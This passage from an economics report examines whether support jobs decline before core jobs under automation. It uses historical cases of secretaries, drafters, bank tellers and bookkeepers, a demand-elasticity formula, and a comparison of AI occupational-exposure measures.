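The number of secretaries, stenographers and typists for every 100 executives, administrators and managers fell from 45 in 1983 to 19 in 1998. Managers alone are a better comparison than managers and professionals combined, because the professionals include millions of nurses and schoolteachers who never had a secretary.

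Administrative support as a whole grew by two million jobs in these years, although its share of all employment fell from about 16 to 14 percent. Receptionists gained jobs, and the number of data entry keyers more than doubled because people had to enter data into the computers. In 1998, the headcount version of the claim would therefore have looked false for clerical workers as a whole but true for secretaries.

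Office support rose from under 12 percent of American employment in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, then fell back to its 1950s level by 2019, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022) from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). *Forked Lightning* uses a narrower definition and finds a steeper fall, from 12.7 percent in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2022.

Typists came much closer than secretaries to disappearing. The number of full-time word processors and typists fell from 282,000 in 2000 to 114,000 in 2010 and 32,000 in 2020, according to *Employed full time*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. FRED's series for secretaries and administrative assistants fell 38 percent, from 3.33 million in 2000 to 2.07 million in 2019. Neither series continues the table above, because both leave out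 part-time workers and the second uses a different category. Typists mostly did one task, so little of their job remained when managers began doing their own typing. Secretaries also answered the phone, dealt with visitors and knew how the office worked, which kept about two million of them in full-time jobs.

Even typists had not disappeared completely, and occupations rarely do. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 census to 2010 and found that only one, the elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

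### What later software did to office support

Many other things changed when the personal computer arrived, so the raw counts cannot show how many jobs it removed. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, come closer to isolating the effect of software, though for a later period. They used about 8 million online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs, from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016, and recorded which software employers asked for. An advertisement for a secretary that mentioned Excel, for example, counted as demand for spreadsheets.

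They first followed the same kinds of job at the same firms over time. When a firm began to ask for new software skills, it also asked for more education, with a large increase in the year of adoption and the next two years. The jobs also grew broader. According to a summary by the Upjohn Institute, which published an early version of the paper, employers kept the old duties and added higher-skill ones. In an announcement from the University of Illinois, Forsythe contrasts an office full of secretaries with one or two people who cover the same tasks and also do accounting, human resources or management work.

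According to NBER's summary, firms had already started asking for more education in the years before they adopted the software, which weakens the link between the two. Some of them may have been upgrading these jobs anyway and bought the software as part of the same plan.

Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. A simple comparison would mislead, because a booming city might buy more software and also hire more people without one causing the other. They therefore used national measures of adoption as an instrument, a variable that predicts how much software an area adopts but should affect its jobs only through that adoption. This condition may not hold, because areas that specialised in the kinds of office work that were computerising nationally may have differed from other areas in ways that also affected hiring.

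In areas where adoption was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between an area and the average, office support employment was about 1 percentage point lower. Office support was then about 13 percent of American employment, so this was roughly one office support job in thirteen. Wages for college graduates in these jobs rose by more than 3 percent. Workers without degrees, who had filled most of the typing pools, did worse, and the remaining jobs increasingly went to graduates.

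Total employment in these areas rose, and the gains went mainly to college-educated women. Forsythe says that the growth came in "exactly the white collar jobs that these office support workers support". The software that reduced support employment was therefore associated with more core employment in the same places, which is good evidence against the idea that core jobs decline soon after support jobs do.

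Wages outside office support fell for people with and without degrees, so core workers did not gain in every way. An earlier version of the paper, Dillender and Forsythe (2019), traced part of that fall to high-skill office occupations. A likely reason is that the remaining support workers had taken on some of the accounting and personnel work of better-paid colleagues. If so, work was now moving down to support staff as well as up to professionals, and this lowered professionals' wages even as their numbers grew.

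These results describe spreadsheets and accounting packages more than word processing. By 2007 most of the typists had already gone and managers had been typing their own letters for years, so the study could not cover the original transfer of that work.

### Drafters and engineers

Drafters turn the designs of engineers and architects into technical drawings. When they drew by hand, a change to the design could mean redrawing a sheet. Computer-aided design (CAD) software let both drafters and engineers alter a drawing on the screen. Building information modelling keeps the plans for a building in one shared digital model. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Drafters*, which reproduces a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast for 2016 to 2026, explains that both technologies let engineers and architects do many of the tasks that drafters used to do.

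The Census Bureau's figures for 1983 and 1998 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2020 come from the same household survey.

| | 1983 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 273,000 | 228,000 | 133,000 |
| Engineers | 1.57 million | 2.05 million | 2.29 million |
| Drafters per 100 engineers | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Between 1998 and 2020, the number of drafters halved while the number of engineers rose by 46 percent. The direction is fairly certain, but the size of the fall is not, because the survey's occupational categories changed over that period and 2020 was a pandemic year. The Bureau's separate count of jobs shows no decline between 2012 and 2019. Athens Tech's *Drafting Technology*, a college course catalogue, quotes that count as 199,800 drafters in 2012, and a later Athens Tech catalogue quotes 200,900 for 2019. The Bureau had forecast faster growth, of 7 percent between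 2016 and 2026, because it expected construction and engineering services to grow enough to outweigh the work that engineers took over.

Engineers did less well than the table suggests. Their number grew by about 47 percent between 1983 and 2020, but so did total employment, so they were 1.6 percent of American workers in both years. This was a slowdown, because engineering had grown much faster than the workforce for most of the twentieth century. CAD, the software that removed the drafters, may also have held back the hiring of engineers, without reducing their number, by making their own design work faster. Slower growth in manufacturing may also have contributed.

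### Did the core follow?

Support jobs fell first in both cases. Secretaries were still among the occupations adding the most jobs in the 1970s, but by 1998 there were nearly a million fewer of them than in 1983. These figures show only that the decline had begun by 1998, not when it started. The same is true of drafters.

Core jobs had not declined by the end of the period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 64.2 million people in management, professional and related jobs in 2019, up from 38.9 million in a somewhat narrower category in 1998. The change in category is too small to hide a decline. There were also more engineers in 2020 than in 1998. The closing of the typing pools in the 1980s would therefore have been a poor early warning for managers, because the lag between support and core was at least twenty years, perhaps closer to forty, and showed no sign of ending.

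Bessen's statistics suggest that secretaries and drafters were part of a wider pattern. Across 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013, employment grew faster in those where more workers used computers, by about 1.7 percent a year at the average level of use. But it grew more slowly when workers in the industry's other occupations used computers more, which left a net gain of about 0.45 percent a year. Well-paid occupations tended to gain jobs and low-paid ones to lose them. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing. Heavy computer use also didn't protect secretaries from decline when their bosses could use computers too.

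The managers' own work was safe in these decades because computers could not do it. A word processor could format a letter to an angry customer but could not decide what to offer. Managers also took over the support work, so that shift could hardly have eliminated them. If software can both write the letter and decide on the offer, neither condition holds, and the history of the typing pool is no basis for estimating how long managers would keep their jobs.

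Secretaries and drafters also should not count as two separate confirmations of the claim that support roles are automated first. Both lost work to the same technology in the same country and decades, because cheap computers let the people who had been giving them instructions do the work themselves.

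## Bank tellers and bookkeepers: how demand changes the outcome

When managers took over their own typing, secretaries lost work and gained little in its place. Bank tellers also lost work to cash machines, but the number of tellers did not fall much for decades. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed tellers to staff them. A short calculation shows how many clients cheaper legal services would have to bring in to save paralegals' jobs in the same way.

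### When a lower price saves the support job

The price of a service, such as drawing up a contract, covers the pay of support workers and core workers, along with other costs such as rent. Let $s$ be the share of the price that pays for support work, and $e$ the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose software raises the productivity of the support workers by $g$.

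Each contract now needs about $g$ less support work, so its cost falls by $s \cdot g$. If the firm passes the whole saving on, clients buy $s \cdot e \cdot g$ more contracts. Each contract takes as much of the lawyer's time as before, so lawyers' employment rises with the number of contracts:

$$\text{change in core employment} \approx s \cdot e \cdot g$$

Paralegals also work on the extra contracts, but they spend $g$ less time on each one:

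$$\text{change in support employment} \approx (s \cdot e - 1) \cdot g$$

Suppose support work makes up 20 percent of the price of a contract, demand elasticity is 1.5 and productivity in support work rises by 30 percent. The price falls by 6 percent and clients buy 9 percent more contracts. Employment rises by 9 percent for lawyers and falls by 21 percent for paralegals. A productivity gain of 30 percent is realistic but high, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gains from AI at 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces.

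Other values of $s$ and $e$ give very different results for the same 30 percent gain:

| Support share of price ($s$) | Demand elasticity ($e$) | Support employment | Core employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −27% | +3% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | −21% | +9% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% | +30% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | −3% | +27% |
| 0.6 | 2 | +6% | +36% |

Support employment grows only if $s \cdot e$ is more than 1. When support work is a fifth of the price, elasticity has to be above 5, which is rare. When it is three-fifths, an elasticity of 1.7 is enough. Higher demand therefore does little to protect jobs whose pay is a small part of the price, as is true of most support roles in a profession. The support ratio falls by about the same amount in every row because higher demand increases both groups by the same proportion.

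### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula is accurate only for small changes. If output per paralegal hour rises by 30 percent and elasticity stays at 1.5, an exact calculation gives a fall of 17 percent for paralegals and a rise of 7 percent for lawyers.

It also assumes that the firm passes on the full saving. If the firm keeps half as profit, the price falls by only 3 percent, so lawyers gain 4.5 percent and paralegals lose 25.5 percent.

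The third assumption is fixed proportions, meaning each contract needs the same amount of lawyers' work however cheap the support work becomes. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a similar condition, that cheaper output expands an occupation if demand is price-elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the workers. Fixed proportions would have been a bad assumption for typists, because managers took over their work.

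AI may also make lawyers more productive. Suppose lawyers' pay is 60 percent of the price, and productivity rises by 10 percent for lawyers and 30 percent for paralegals. The price then falls by 12 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by 18 percent, so lawyer jobs grow by 8 percent and paralegal jobs shrink by 12 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, purchases rise by only 6 percent, so lawyer jobs shrink by 4 percent and paralegal jobs by 24 percent. When demand responds weakly to price, core jobs can therefore start to decline at the same time as support jobs.

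The boost to core jobs from cheaper support work also has a limit. If paralegals' work became free, the price would fall by 20 percent and, at an elasticity of 1.5, lawyers' employment would rise by about 40 percent. After that, no support costs would be left to cut, and the number of lawyers would depend on what happened to their own tasks.

### Why demand runs out

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, uses a simpler version of the formula in which labour makes up the whole price, so employment changes by $(e - 1) \cdot g$. Bessen's main point is that $e$ changes. When cloth was expensive, people bought one set of clothes. As the price fell, they bought more clothes, and then curtains. Once most people had all the cloth they wanted, further price drops increased sales very little.

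Bessen estimated how elasticity changed in three American industries:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

During the 19th century, output per worker in the cotton industry rose almost 30-fold, but consumption rose 100-fold, so it needed about three times as much labour. Cotton and related synthetic-fabric mills still employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, and some to trade.

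Of these six estimates, only the one for cars in 1910 is above 5, the level needed for support jobs to grow when support makes up a fifth of the price. Demand for professional services may differ from demand for cloth, since people who have never been able to afford a lawyer might buy a lot of cheap legal advice. Even then, the history of cloth suggests that support jobs could grow for years and then shrink without any change in the pace of automation.

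*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems competing with people for jobs at different elasticities. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI did about a third of the work in every case, so its share of the work would not have shown how much unemployment would rise.

### Cash machines and the number of tellers

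Banks had a strong reason to install cash machines because a transaction cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Citibank bet $50 million on the machines in 1977, although many of its customers at first preferred to wait in line for a person. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, according to the economics blog Econlife (2015). The number of tellers also grew, from about 500,000 to 527,000.

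*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains why. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers per urban branch fell from 20 to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent as banks competed for market share. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling the bank's other products, especially to small businesses.

By those figures, a bank with 100 branches and 2,000 tellers in 1988 would have had 143 branches and 1,859 tellers in 2004, a 7 percent fall in tellers. Demand saved most, but not all, of the urban jobs that the machines would have removed. In the formula, $s \cdot e$ was about 0.8.

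Even that probably gives the cash machine too much credit. Oks quotes the economist David Autor as saying that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. If deregulation accounted for half of the new branches, the bank would have grown to about 2,430 tellers without the machines. The machines would have eliminated almost a quarter of those jobs. The total would still have looked stable, because deregulation added tellers while the machines removed them.

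Results from a single firm may also not hold for its whole industry, because firms compete for market share. A bank that opens a branch takes some customers from nearby banks, so demand is more elastic for one firm than for the industry. If a law firm uses AI to cut its prices, wins clients and hires paralegals, paralegals at other firms may lose work.

### What mobile banking did

The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, according to Oks, who blames the smartphone. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Changes in the law helped customers bank without branches. Congress gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as ink in 2000, and an act of 2003 made it possible to deposit a cheque by phone.

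The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives the latest official count, 339,200 jobs in 2025. This is higher than the 2022 figure because it includes part-time workers, not because teller employment recovered. The best comparison is probably with the University of Michigan's Ford School figure of roughly 600,000 tellers in 2010, which would mean a fall of about 43 percent in 15 years. The Bureau expects another 13 percent decline, to 294,500, by 2035.

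Oks argues that mobile banking removed the reason for having branches. That is right in the long run, and branches per person have fallen by almost 30 percent since 2009. But banks seem to have cut tellers before they cut many branches. In 2019, Brookings noted that the country had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, and concluded that tellers had survived both the cash machine and the phone. But the number of full-time tellers had already fallen by 29 percent by 2016. Anyone who judged the occupation by the number of branches would have missed the decline for years.

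The demand formula cannot describe this period, because customers preferred mobile banking to branches and cheaper branches would not have brought them back. Earlier, cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In a Financial Times column of June 2026, summarised by AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools, Carl Benedikt Frey suggests asking whether customers can do without a job as well as whether a machine can do it.

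### Is a teller a support worker?

Tellers are poor evidence for the claim that support roles are automated first, because they do not clearly support a core role. A paralegal does research that a lawyer checks and uses, whereas a teller cashes a customer's cheque without passing the work to a colleague. Head tellers supervise other tellers, and loan officers are not involved in cashing cheques.

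The Bureau's description gives tellers one supporting duty, referring customers interested in a loan or another product to the right colleague. Some tellers later become loan officers. The two jobs also differ in pay and education, as support and core roles usually do. Tellers earned a median of $43,030 in 2025 and typically need a high school diploma, while loan officers earned $76,690 and typically need a bachelor's degree. As tellers shifted from counting money toward selling, they became a little more like support staff, but most of their work still did not involve a loan officer.

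A better test within a bank would compare loan officers with the clerks who assemble loan applications for them. Bessen dates the first fully automatic loan application system to 1972, five years before Citibank's investment in cash machines. So software was doing part of the loan officer's central task, judging an application, before most customers had used a machine to withdraw cash. Schickling reports that banks still hired more loan officers, credit analysts and personal bankers as they expanded, but gives no numbers, so this is weaker evidence than the teller counts.

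If loan officers are the core role, banks began automating core tasks at least as early as clerical ones, but the clerical jobs were still the ones that eventually shrank. That counts against the claim that support tasks are automated first and in favour of the claim that support jobs shrink first.

### Bookkeepers, accountants and the spreadsheet

Bookkeeping clerks are closer to a support role. They record transactions, reconcile accounts and usually report major discrepancies to accountants or auditors. But only 14 percent work in the professional services industry, which includes accounting firms. Many of the others keep the books for a building company or a shop, sometimes alone, and may have no accountant on site.

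In the popular story, spreadsheets eliminated bookkeeping jobs but created even more jobs for accountants and analysts. Changing one assumption in a budget had meant recalculating it by hand. With spreadsheets it took seconds, so managers asked for many versions of the budget and hired people to interpret them. In April 2026, Bank of America's economists gave a short version of this story, arguing that Excel had expanded accounting departments.

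The official counts are less dramatic:

| | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Accountants and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,532,400 (2025) | 1,579,800 (2024) |
| Median pay in 2025 | $50,670 | $83,680 |
| Typical education | Some college | Bachelor's degree |
| Projected change over ten years | −6% | +5% |

These figures come from the Bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* and *Accountants and Auditors*. More than forty years after the first spreadsheets, there are still almost as many clerks as accountants. The number of clerks fell by about a third between 1980 and 2018, according to Autor and Thompson, but the occupation still has a million and a half jobs, so it has not been "wiped out".

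The Bureau expects the decline to continue because software lets fewer clerks do the same amount of work. It projects a loss of about 8,600 jobs a year. Employers could manage that without dismissals, because far more clerks than that retire or change occupation each year. If the projections for clerks and accountants are both right, the number of clerks for every 100 accountants will fall from about 97 now to about 87 by the mid-2030s.

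Another Bureau of Labor Statistics article compared job growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–2018 with projections to 2029 for occupations that writers on automation often cite as at risk. It found little sign that job losses were generally accelerating. Forecasts made before 2020 are a limited guide to the effects of AI since then, but the article is good evidence that office software reduced such jobs slowly.

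Demand probably explains why bookkeepers did worse than tellers when both faced automation. Autor and Thompson think companies may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted. If so, the elasticity of demand was near zero, and under the formula the loss for clerks would be nearly as large as the gain in productivity.

The same reasoning creates a problem for the second half of the popular story. Accountants' gain from cheaper bookkeeping is $s \cdot e \cdot g$, so if elasticity was near zero, cheaper bookkeeping cannot have created many jobs for them. Growth in accounting and analysis must have come mostly from elsewhere. The most likely source is accountants' own use of spreadsheets, which made analysis cheaper, and demand for analysis does seem to grow when its price falls. This fits Bessen's wider finding that occupations that use computers heavily grow and take work from others.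 New tax and audit rules and a larger economy would also have added work.

The case of bookkeepers and accountants therefore supports the headcount version of the claim, since the support role shrank and the core role did not. It does not support the lag version, because the Bureau expects the number of accountants to still be rising in 2034, half a century after clerks began losing work to spreadsheets.

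### Opposite lessons from the same tellers

Politicians and economists have used bank tellers to argue both sides of the debate about automation and jobs. Barack Obama cited cash machines as a technology that removed jobs. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited them in 2017 as a reason not to worry. More recently, Vice-President J. D. Vance said the United States has more tellers today than when the cash machine was created.

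Oks calls Vance's claim wrong and says there are far fewer tellers now. The answer depends on which counts are used and the starting year. The Ford School gives just under 300,000 tellers for 1970, soon after the first American cash machines, so the Bureau's 339,200 for 2025 is slightly higher, if the two counts are comparable. The 2025 figure is far below the totals for 2000 and 2010. Total employment has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of the workforce on any count. Vance's claim may be literally true, but it is a poor basis for optimism about an occupation that has lost around 40 percent of its jobs since 2010.

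Economists who agree on the figures draw different lessons from them. *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts Bank of America's argument that cheaper branches led to more tellers with Oks's reply that "paradigm replacement, not task automation" is what displaces workers. Schickling accepts both parts of this history and argues that AI is still in its cash-machine phase, because occupations highly exposed to AI have kept pace with the rest of the labour market.

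Schickling may be right about the phase, but that is not very reassuring. Teller numbers were also stable in 2009, when the iPhone was two years old. We would expect stable employment in an exposed occupation whether or not a change of this kind was about to happen. The cash-machine phase lasted more than thirty years, but we can infer little from that about how long an AI phase would last, because AI can already do the separate tasks and, increasingly, the whole job a customer wants done.

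The distinction also affects the order in which jobs disappear. If AI makes a law firm's support work cheaper, the paralegals lose and the lawyers gain, as in the formula. If clients have a chatbot write their wills instead, the firm needs fewer hours from everyone who worked on wills. A 20 percent fall in clients cuts the work of lawyers and paralegals by about 20 percent at the same time. When a bank closes a branch, the teller and loan officer positions there disappear on the same day, and the loan officer keeps a job only if people who apply for loans online still need a loan officer.

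## What task-exposure studies say about the order

AI has not been in offices long enough to produce the decades of job counts that exist for typists and bank tellers, so economists have tried to estimate which jobs it could affect by scoring the tasks in each one. If machines take over support tasks before core tasks, paralegals should score higher than lawyers, and clerks higher than managers. On some of the most widely used measures, lawyers and managers score as high or higher.

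The sequencing claim could be wrong about AI, or this result could come from how researchers build the scores. A small example shows how much the result depends on the scoring method.

### Scoring a paralegal and a lawyer

Most recent exposure scores start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists about 20 tasks for a typical job. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rates each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both rated the tasks.

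A task counts as 1 if the model alone would be enough, as 0.5 if the worker would also need software built around the model, such as a link to the firm's files, and as 0 if neither would halve the time. The occupation's score is the average:

$$E = D + \delta S$$

where $D$ is the share of tasks with direct exposure, $S$ the share that needs added software, and $\delta$ the credit for that second group, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half in their preferred version.

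Here are five invented tasks for each job, with the share of the week that each one takes:

| Paralegal | Rating | Time | Lawyer | Rating | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise depositions | 1 | 30% | Draft contracts | 1 | 20% |
| Write routine letters | 1 | 10% | Draft briefs | 1 | 15% |
| Search a case-law database | 0.5 | 30% | Write letters of advice | 1 | 10% |
| Update the firm's case files | 0.5 | 10% | Negotiate settlements | 0 | 35% |
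| Set up exhibits in the courtroom | 0 | 20% | Argue in court | 0 | 20% |

If every task counts equally, the paralegal and the lawyer both score 60 percent. This tie depends on giving half credit to tasks that need added software. With no credit for those tasks, the paralegal would score 40 percent, and with full credit 80 percent, while the lawyer would score 60 percent either way. The comparison can therefore support either order of automation, depending on the credit chosen.

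Weighting the tasks by time keeps the paralegal's exposure at 60 percent but lowers the lawyer's from 60 to 45, because negotiation and court take up more than half of the lawyer's week. Studies that tried different weights found that their overall results hardly changed, but those results are averages across hundreds of occupations, and the weights can still change how any two occupations compare.

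In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) ran a version of this experiment on the whole economy. They had seven AI models rate 18,796 tasks under an updated rubric, then varied the credit $\delta$ from 0 to 1. With the usual half credit, the version of their index that they fitted to observed AI use counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores, but it counted more when only direct exposure was included. They call the size of the credit "a choice that no data can settle".

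The ratings also change as AI improves. In 2023 the raters imagined a chatbot with little access to anything else. Mouchel and colleagues told theirs to imagine an agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software through the employee's own account. Under those instructions, searching a case-law database would probably count as 1, which would raise the invented paralegal's score to 70 percent and leave the lawyer's at 60. As more of the missing software comes into use, the paralegal's score moves towards 80, so scores from 2023 may understate the exposure of support workers whose tasks mostly needed a connection to another system.

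Exposure estimates also depend on the rater. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a replication in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied the 2023 rubric to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and their estimates of average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent.

### Which jobs come out on top

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published an index of occupations' exposure to AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked 2,000 online workers whether ten AI applications, such as reading comprehension and image recognition, related to each of 52 human abilities. An occupation's score depends on how much it uses those abilities, not on its individual tasks. Because speaking, reading and explaining count heavily, lawyers and teachers rank among the most exposed, and pay rises with exposure more strongly on this index than on any of the other measures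 in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. Within a profession, the core role mostly scores higher than the support roles.

The 2021 and 2023 scores are one of the two most closely correlated pairs of measures in that comparison. Their agreement is weaker evidence if, as Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, both largely re-label how much thinking a job involves. In that case, a lawyer scores high because the job consists of reading, writing and reasoning. A paralegal does the same things, so the scores are of little use for predicting which of the two jobs will be automated first. Both scores are now outdated as descriptions of what AI can do, although *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) finds that policy research still builds on the 2023 set.

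Exposure rises only moderately with pay. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the 2023 scores and the logarithm of average pay, so differences in pay account for less than a fifth of the differences in exposure. The most exposed jobs are in the middle of the pay range, not at the top. Support workers can therefore score above the professionals they assist, even though well-paid work has a high average score.

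The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published an index in 2025 that covers jobs worldwide and tries to separate those that AI could automate from those it could help with. Clerical work ranks highest. Women hold most clerical jobs, so this fits the finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that 8.5 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men in high-income countries are in highly exposed jobs. Among the broad indices, the ILO's result is the most favorable to the claim that support roles are automated before core roles, though many clerks do not work for a professional.

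Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores tasks by how easy they should be for machines in principle and gets nearly the opposite result. One criterion is how much people differ in their ability at a task, on the theory that evolution has had little time to perfect the skills that vary most, such as mathematics. Managers, scientists and engineers score highest. The index correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 scores, so it may share their tendency to rate mental work highly.

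### Measures based on what people do with AI

The AI company Anthropic published a measure in 2026, by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, that counts a task only if people already use its model, Claude, for it at work. The task must appear at least 100 times in the data, and must have scored at least 0.5 in 2023. Its coverage is then

$$0.5 + 0.5a$$

where $a$ is the share of the use that is automated, meaning that Claude does the task in the worker's place. If 60 percent of the use of Claude for deposition summaries is automated, that task counts as 80 percent covered. If the task turns up 99 times, it counts as zero. Anthropic then weights the tasks by the time they take.

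Computer programmers come first, at 75 percent. CBS News lists the rest of the top ten, which includes data entry keyers and medical record specialists (both 67 percent), financial and investment analysts (57 percent), software quality assurance analysts (52 percent) and, in tenth place, computer user support specialists (47 percent). Support jobs and professional jobs are mixed together, so the ranking fits neither a support-first nor a core-first order.

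This measure comes closer than the older scores to testing the task version of the claim, because it counts work that AI does, not only work it could do. But the people who use Claude are not representative of all workers. Many are programmers, while many lawyers use specialised legal products that don't appear in Anthropic's data. The 2023 filter is also a problem, because if the raters wrongly decided that AI could not help with a task, even heavy use of Claude for it would count as zero.

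Microsoft's measure, by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, matches conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to work activities that are broader than O\*NET's tasks. It accounts for whether the AI succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. Like Anthropic's data, it shows AI use concentrated in information work. This is less helpful for working out which roles in a profession are automated first, because a paralegal and a lawyer both do information work, and broad activities blur the difference between them.

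*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, by Steele and Cruz, presents a measure based on Claude and ChatGPT use and compares it with six others. The measure still involves a lot of guesswork, even though it uses real data. Steele and Cruz assume that AI could do 80 percent of the work in the most-used tasks and 5 percent in tasks for which nobody used Claude, which make up 85 percent of all tasks. Database and business intelligence specialists top their ranking. Routine office jobs rank lower than they do on the 2023 scores because few people had used Claude or ChatGPT for those tasks, while teaching jobs rank high because people often ask Claude for lesson plans.

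The seven measures agree on very little. Anthropic's measure and Steele and Cruz's correlate at 0.89, but they share much of their data. The three oldest measures that do not rely on Felten's method (one based on patents, one based on a checklist for machine learning, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities) hardly correlate with one another or with the newer ones. The machine-learning checklist ranks mechanical drafters first, which fits what CAD did to drafting, and morticians second, which is harder to explain.

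Steele and Cruz respond by averaging five of the measures, leaving out the ones from Frey and Osborne and from Anthropic. By that average, routine office jobs are the most exposed group and physical jobs the least. This supports the claim for clerical workers, but averaging does not remove errors the measures share, such as mistakes in the 2023 raters' view of what AI could do.

### What reinforcement learning can teach a machine

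Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index measures how easily AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning. Clerks take half of the top ten places, and the others include proofreaders, statistical assistants and tax preparers. Chief executives score high on the 2023 measure but low on this one, because running a company is hard to simulate and the result is hard to score. Across all occupations, exposure is highest in the eighth of ten pay groups. By seniority, it is lowest for executives, below entry-level workers.

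Across occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores. But almost half of all tasks need a physical body, and both measures give most of those tasks a low score. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink looked only at tasks a computer could do, the correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the 2023 human ratings was slightly negative.

Exposure measures agree that an office worker is more exposed than a stonemason, which makes them look reliable, but they agree much less about which of two office workers is more exposed. The claim that support roles are automated before core roles depends on the second comparison, especially in law firms and accounting offices, where nearly all the work is digital.

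However, the index is biased towards predicting that support roles will be automated first, because its raters knew the job title when they scored each task. Its prediction also depends on someone paying to build a training environment, and clerks' low pay weakens the case for building one to replace them.

### The government's four levels

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has tried to settle some of this by combining measures. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026 alongside its ten-year job projections, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It draws on Felten's index, the 2023 scores, a third set of theoretical ratings by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, and the Anthropic and Microsoft measures.

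BLS ranks occupations within each source on a scale from 0 to 1. For each occupation, it takes the median rank from the three theoretical sources and the median from the two sources on actual use. An algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians. An occupation ranked 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50 on the three theoretical measures gets 0.85, so one unusual measure has little influence.

Taking a majority vote is sensible if the sources are independent, but they overlap. Eisfeldt and colleagues had an older AI model apply the 2023 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's measure filters its tasks by the 2023 ratings. Three of the five sources therefore depend on one question that Eloundou and colleagues wrote. Two of the three sources in the theoretical group use that rubric, so they will usually outvote Felten's index.

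BLS put 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, in the very high exposure group, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. Occupations in that group can have opposite prospects. BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, and the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent.

BLS says its exposure categories are "not a forecast of employment growth or decline", and they don't estimate the probability that employers will adopt AI or replace workers with it. The categories are relative, so "very high" means higher than most other occupations, not high in absolute terms. The theoretical sources are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023, which makes the ranking weak evidence about which jobs will be automated first. There are also only four broad levels, so a support role and its core role will often fall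 in the same one.

### Support and core, pair by pair

The most direct way to test the claim is to compare a profession's support and core jobs on the same measure. The table below does this with published scores. When only one of the two jobs is in a measure's top ten, the other can score no higher than the tenth-place job, so the table gives that score as an upper limit.

| Support role and core role | Measure | Support | Core | Support higher? |
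|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal, lawyer | Frey and Osborne (2013) | 94% | 3.5% | Yes |
| Legal support workers, all legal occupations | Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) | 1.29 | 1.38 | No |
| Paralegal, lawyer | Eloundou and colleagues, human raters | 45% | 48% | No, but close |
| Payroll clerk, accountant | Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 75 | 70 or less | Yes |
| Financial clerk, financial analyst | Anthropic | 47% or less | 57% | No |
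| Medical record specialist, physician | Anthropic | 67% | 47% or less | Yes |
| Medical assistant, physician | Steele and Cruz, average of five | Below the middle | Near the middle | Probably not |
| Programmer, software developer | Anthropic | 75% | 47% or less | Yes |

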